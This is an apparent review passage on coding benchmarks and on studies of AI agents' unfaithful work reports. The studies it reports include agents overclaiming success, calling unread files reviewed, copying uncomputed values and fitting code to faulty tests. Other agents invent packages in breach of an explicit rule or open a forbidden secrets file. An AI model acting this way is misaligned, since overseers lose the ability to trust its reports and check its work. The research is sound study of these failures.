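In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to build maintainers' standards into an automatic score. They work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. A change scores 0 if it fails any *blocking* criterion, meaning one that would lead a maintainer to refuse the change. Otherwise, it scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. As with ProRubric's groups, a model can't make up for a serious fault by collecting easy points.

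Automated tests check some of the criteria, and an AI judge checks others, such as readability. The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. They should fail, because a test that passes hasn't detected the fault. Before finishing a task, the maintainers tried to earn a passing score with a lazy or deliberately wrong solution. They also wrote a correct but unusual solution to make sure the criteria would accept it.

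One task asked for a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines another way. The user would see the same text, so a test of the output would pass. The change failed the maintainer's criteria because later changes to the function would affect only the first line of a long warning.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. It puts more emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in related code that the request didn't mention. Scores fell for every model that Cognition compared, though by very different amounts.

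| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on the new version. At least 45% of its changes must have met every blocking criterion, because an acceptable change can score below 100%.

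The lower scores on the new version don't show how much the models neglect quality, because the tasks also became harder. The reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than before. FrontierCode's score also still comes from a rubric that maintainers wrote in advance, not from maintainers reading each change, so it could become less informative over time if developers train models to meet similar criteria. Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, but its own model, SWE-2, dropped from third place to sixth among the eight models it listed.

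*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, even though two held the top places on its index of AI capabilities.

### Learned substitution or an incomplete measure

A gap between test scores and useful work can arise in two ways. A model may be worse at writing clean code than at writing code that runs, a weakness the tests didn't measure. Or training it to pass tests may have taught it to put less effort into clean code than it otherwise would. To tell which happened, researchers need to measure qualities the training didn't reward, in the same model before and after training.

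METR's studies offer some indirect evidence for the simpler explanation, though they didn't make that comparison. In the 2025 study, the agent never saw the tests, and its changes that passed had formatting and documentation problems about as often as those that failed. If the agent had passed by neglecting formatting and documentation, we would expect the passing changes to have more of these problems, but only four changes passed, so the comparison is weak. In the 2026 study, maintainers accepted changes from newer models more often. The acceptance rate may have risen more slowly than the test scores, but METR found no clear difference when it counted only models that were the best available at their release.

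The experiments with medical rubrics compared models before and after training and found that training made their answers worse. But much of the harm looks like over-recording. As Mahmoud and colleagues' model met more of the criteria for including things, its answers contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false did not rise. The model had surrounded the useful part with a lot of extra material that was roughly as accurate. In one case from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the answer still advised calling an ambulance, but only after more than 2,000 characters.

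When the researchers halved the maximum length, answers became 42% shorter but hardly any more appropriate. If padding had been the only problem, the shorter answers should have been much better. The model seems to have used even its limited space for points that were easy to earn.

Recent coding models provide some evidence against substitution. According to *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning. SWE-2 scored 5.8 points higher than Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 1.1, and 6.2 points higher on the stricter version released the following month. If the extra training had mainly taught SWE-2 to satisfy the checks it was trained on, its lead should have shrunk when the criteria covered more of what maintainers want. But Kimi K3 had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how that earlier training affected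 its code.

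## AI agents' records of their own work

An AI agent that works alone for hours leaves an account of what it did, and people often read the account instead of checking the work itself, such as the code. If the agent reports success it never achieved, the account is a performative record, and it can mislead other AI agents as well as people.

### Who reads an agent's records

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long job an agent keeps logs and condenses earlier steps into summaries. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) includes instructions for writing summaries that cover what is complete and what remains, so that the agent can reuse information, avoid repeating work and keep the task going.

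The agent therefore reads its own notes. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe several other readers. Programmers hand over a task and come back to a report, a new agent may have to resume the work, and a grader may give credit for what the report claims.

Agents need these records even though some are wrong. *StateWise* (2026) compared agents whose memory contained a correct entry, a false one or neither. They scored 80.7% on task outcomes with the correct entry and 45.3% with neither. Agents without an entry did only modestly better than those with the false one because they lacked information they needed.

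### Reports that overstate the work

Yang's team also checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate set of cases, a programmer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. About 69% of those claims overstated success. One agent said it had fixed an error about missing database tables, but the programmer restarted the server and got the same error. The agent's routine had been discarding every database command.

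In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a program before its release. Each set was small enough for the model to take in at once, and nobody pressured the agents to claim success. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single distinctive line of it. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed in its report to have read everything or didn't mention the unread files.

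Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. They missed more because they skipped files, but their false claim also took away the user's reason to check those files.

### When an agent trusts a false record

Suppose an agent trying to turn on a phone's Wi-Fi taps the switch, but the tap doesn't register. The agent's log contains the tap and a note that the task is complete, while the screen still shows the Wi-Fi as off. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens next.

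They studied *decision models*, which choose an agent's next action from a list and are faster and cheaper than a model that writes out its reasoning. A decision model reads the goal, the log of earlier steps and the latest observation, such as a text description of the screen. They prepared 1,235 decision points from phone use, simulated household tasks and a simulated online shop. They made five versions of each, varying whether the log contained the action, whether it included a claim of success and whether the observation showed success, so that they could measure the effect of each separately.

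When the record contained a claim of success but the observation showed failure, four decision models still declared the task complete, moved on to the next step or bought the product in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the setting. In all twelve combinations of model and setting, either the logged action or the claim of success influenced the decision more than the observation did.

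The researchers had written those claims themselves, so they also had a language model summarize 200 failed phone steps. It could see that the screen hadn't changed, but 78 of its summaries (39%) still reported success. An honest summary made a large difference to how often the decision model wrongly declared the task complete:

| Decision model | After a false summary | After an honest summary |
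|---|---|---|
| decider-4b | 77% | 26% |
| Kev-4B | 94% | 48% |
| Jev | 80% | 27% |

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that these figures don't measure how common the problem is in deployed agents. They constructed the failures deliberately, and nobody knows how often actions fail unnoticed in ordinary use. The 39% is the share of failed steps that one model misreported, not the share of steps that fail. The same model decided which summaries counted as claiming success, and no person checked its decisions.

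Deleting the record would be a poor remedy. Without it, one decision model failed to recognize 93% of the completed phone tasks, because it could no longer determine what the agent had already done.

A better remedy was to block decisions when the model's internal activity suggested that the last step had failed. In live tests where 30% of actions were made to fail, this raised success on household tasks from 42.5% to 61.2%. Random blocking did nearly as well there (58.2%), because most of the blocked steps really had failed and retrying was usually right. In the shop, where random blocking did harm, the method raised success from 8.5% to 13.5%.

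### Results that nobody computed

An agent can also hand in a result without doing the work that should have produced it. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, looked for this in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They tried to trace the values in each answer to the output of commands the agent had run, the files it had read or the text of the task. They flagged an answer if the agent was required to compute a value but had copied it from the task or written it with no traceable source. Most flagged answers contained values with no traceable source.

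They also reran the benchmark's grader to find agents that had claimed success on work that failed. Both counts are out of the same 97 tasks, and the results for the last three models come from a later set of runs.

| Model | Required result not computed | Confirmed false claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25 | 27 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 38 | 35 |
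| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13 | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 42 | 13 |

Some of these runs had received full marks. Among the original five models, the share of recorded passes with an uncomputed result ranged from 1 of 22 for Claude Opus 5 to 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model had helped label most of the flagged answers, so the researchers checked two sets by hand. All 14 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and all 49 from GPT-5.6 Sol had been flagged correctly. False positives are therefore unlikely for those two models, but the check doesn't measure how many uncomputed results the method missed.

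The values with no source matched the benchmark's answers. The model may have remembered them from its training or worked them out without running any code. Sediqin and colleagues stress that their verdict doesn't show an intention to cheat. But a user without an answer key can't tell a value like this from a wrong guess.

The false claims also vary in seriousness. About half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's false claims had no concrete defect behind them. In these cases, the agent typically claimed to have passed every check when its own figures fell slightly short.

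The rate of uncomputed results also depends on the kind of task. On Terminal-Bench, where tests check the final state of a computer system, the rate was only 4.5% to 12.1%. Many of those tasks require working code, so there are few single values for an agent to copy or invent.

### Invented software packages

An agent that sets up a program usually has to install packages of code that other people wrote. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, gave agents projects that needed a package they couldn't obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a replacement or changed the tests. The right response was to report that the setup was impossible.

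With the setup program SetupX, agents invented the package in all 16 runs. Matter then added a rule that forbade replacements and told agents to report the problem instead, but they still invented the package in 15 of 24 runs. Some agents quoted the rule before breaking it, and one described the replacement as "the expected environment setup". SetupX mostly counted such runs as successes.

Matter built a simpler agent to test what would work better. Asking the agent to report whether the tests passed, rather than to make them pass, didn't help. It invented a package in all 24 runs under each wording. A tool for reporting problems didn't help by itself either, because neither of the two models tested ever used it.

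A direct rule against replacements worked much better. GPT-5.6 Luna stopped and reported the problem in all 16 runs. Qwen3.5-Plus still invented a package in 3 runs, and in the other 13 it kept trying until it ran out of steps. When Matter also provided the reporting tool and ended the run once the agent used it, neither model invented a package in any of 16 runs. On a project where setup was possible, the agents always succeeded, so the rule hadn't made them give up on feasible work.

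The surrounding instructions also affected the results. In Repo2Run, another setup program, all 16 runs still passed the tests with an invented package after Matter added the rule and a way to report the problem. When Matter made reporting available like every other action, 13 runs still did so. None did after Matter also replaced instructions that emphasized passing the tests and removed a reminder that followed every step. Matter made those last two changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The samples were also small, with only two impossible projects in the later tests.

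### Agents that admitted failure

Agents sometimes admit that they have failed a task. In Ghosh (2026), *Signed RL Environments*, the small open model Qwen3.5-4B failed all three attempts at a programming task, but truthfully stated in two of its three reports that the tests had failed.

Three attempts at one task are very little evidence, but *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested the same model on 36 impossible tasks. In 23 runs, the model said it hadn't finished. In the other 13, it declared the task done but disclosed the problem, for example by reporting that it had changed a faulty test. It never hid a failure, which suggests that it does so in less than about 8% of runs in this setting.

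Stronger models disclosed less until someone asked. Ghosh also gave Claude models programming tasks with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. In 55 runs, the model passed by writing code to fit the faulty test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 produced 52 of these runs and never mentioned the shortcut while they worked, mostly because they wrote no messages. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models disclosed the shortcut in all 55 runs.

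The request for a report covered anything the user should know, which invited candour. But Smyth and colleagues had also asked their agents to explain how they covered the files, and most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. One shortcut in a short program may be easier to report accurately than a few unread files in a long review.

### Records made by the environment

A principal can avoid relying on an agent's account of its work by having the system it runs in keep a separate record. In Ghosh's signed environments, a program that the agent can't reach records each command, its result and the state of the files as the agent works. The program signs the record cryptographically, so anyone can detect a later change. If the agent reports that the tests passed, a grader can check that claim against the recorded test run.

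Such a record can reveal things that are no longer visible at the end of the job. In 5 of 40 runs for *Truthgate*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported that the tests had passed before it had run them, much as the Canadian nurses ticked boxes for steps that hadn't happened yet. The tests then failed, and the agent corrected all five reports, so the final versions showed no sign of the earlier claims.

It can also catch rule violations that don't change the result. In another of Ghosh's tasks, agents had to replace a leaked access key without opening a file of other secrets. They opened the file in 11 of 24 runs, often during a final search for leftover copies of the old key. Many of these agents were apparently trying to be thorough. Adding a paragraph that restated the rule and explained that it applied to searches reduced the count to 0 of 24.

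This kind of record takes none of the agent's working time because the agent doesn't have to write it. But the record proves only that something happened, not that it was useful. A log can show that an agent opened a file, but not that it understood the contents. A signed test result is also only as informative as the test.

Someone still has to interpret the record. In *Truthgate*, fixed rules applied to the environment's records found only 27 of the 55 shortcuts, while an AI judge that read the full record found all of them. The judge did equally well with only the agents' final reports, because those reports were candid. In the signed environments, the grader checks only certain lines of each report, so an agent could still make false claims in the rest.

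### Error, habit and reward-seeking

An agent might falsely report success because it misunderstood what happened, because it usually writes reports that way, or because it is trying to earn a reward. Each cause calls for a different remedy, but all three can produce the same sentence in a report.

In *AgentSWE* (2026), which asks coding agents to build or improve other agents, the record failed to support nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. Honest mistakes alone could produce much of this imbalance, which looks like a bias towards claiming success. An agent that wrongly thinks it has finished will stop and write its report, while one that wrongly thinks it has failed may keep working.

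The decision models in *Claim Laundering* had the evidence, so missing information doesn't explain the results. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared failed and successful phone steps that had all been recorded as successful. Given one of each, a simple classifier using the models' internal activity identified the failed step 74% to 79% of the time. The models' own decisions identified it only 51% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

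This suggests that the models habitually trust records, and they seem to have done so before the training that turned them from language models into decision models. In one model without that training, a claim of success made a decision to stop about 1.7 times as likely, while a screen that showed success had almost no effect. Further training on phone examples reduced one decision model's false completions on phone tasks from 91% to 47%, but left its errors in the shop at 100%. It had apparently learned what failure looks like on a phone, but not to trust the observation in general. These tests cover how models read records, but not why they write false ones.

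Ghosh found some evidence that the shortcuts in *Truthgate* were habitual. In 16 of the 55 runs, the model wrote the shortcut into its first version of the program, before running any test. Shortcuts were no more likely after a series of failed tests, so they weren't simply a last resort. Adding a sentence that forbade this kind of shortcut reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's use of it from 22 of 60 tasks to 1.

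Telling the model only that the session was recorded cut the number to 6. When Ghosh also offered it a tool described as private and unrecorded, it took the shortcut on 4 tasks, but never with that tool. The first result might suggest that the model was avoiding detection, but the second doesn't fit that explanation well. Ghosh concludes that the data can't show whether the drop came from a reminder of good practice or an expectation of being caught.

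Matter's agents sometimes quoted the rule before breaking it, so they can't simply have missed it. They may have been pursuing the reward they associated with passing tests, or they may have convinced themselves that the rule didn't apply. Their written reasoning is consistent with both explanations.

There is better evidence that some verifiers would reward false reports. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) had AI judges assess simulated customer-service conversations. The judges compared an agent that admitted failure with one that falsely claimed success. Both had failed, but in roughly 70% to 82% of pairs the judges considered the honest agent more likely to have failed. If developers used judges like these to score answers during training, as they do with rubrics, a model could score higher by claiming success than by admitting failure.

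Advani also found that agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of failures on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome. The customer's ability to check may explain the lower rate, but telecom was the only setting with this feature, and it differed from the others in other ways too.

None of these studies compared models trained with and without a reward for claiming success, so they can't show that such rewards caused the false reports. A researcher could train two copies of the same model, one scored on its own reports and the other on the environment's record, and compare their reports on new tasks. A difference could persist even on tasks that nobody scores, because habits rewarded in training can continue afterward.
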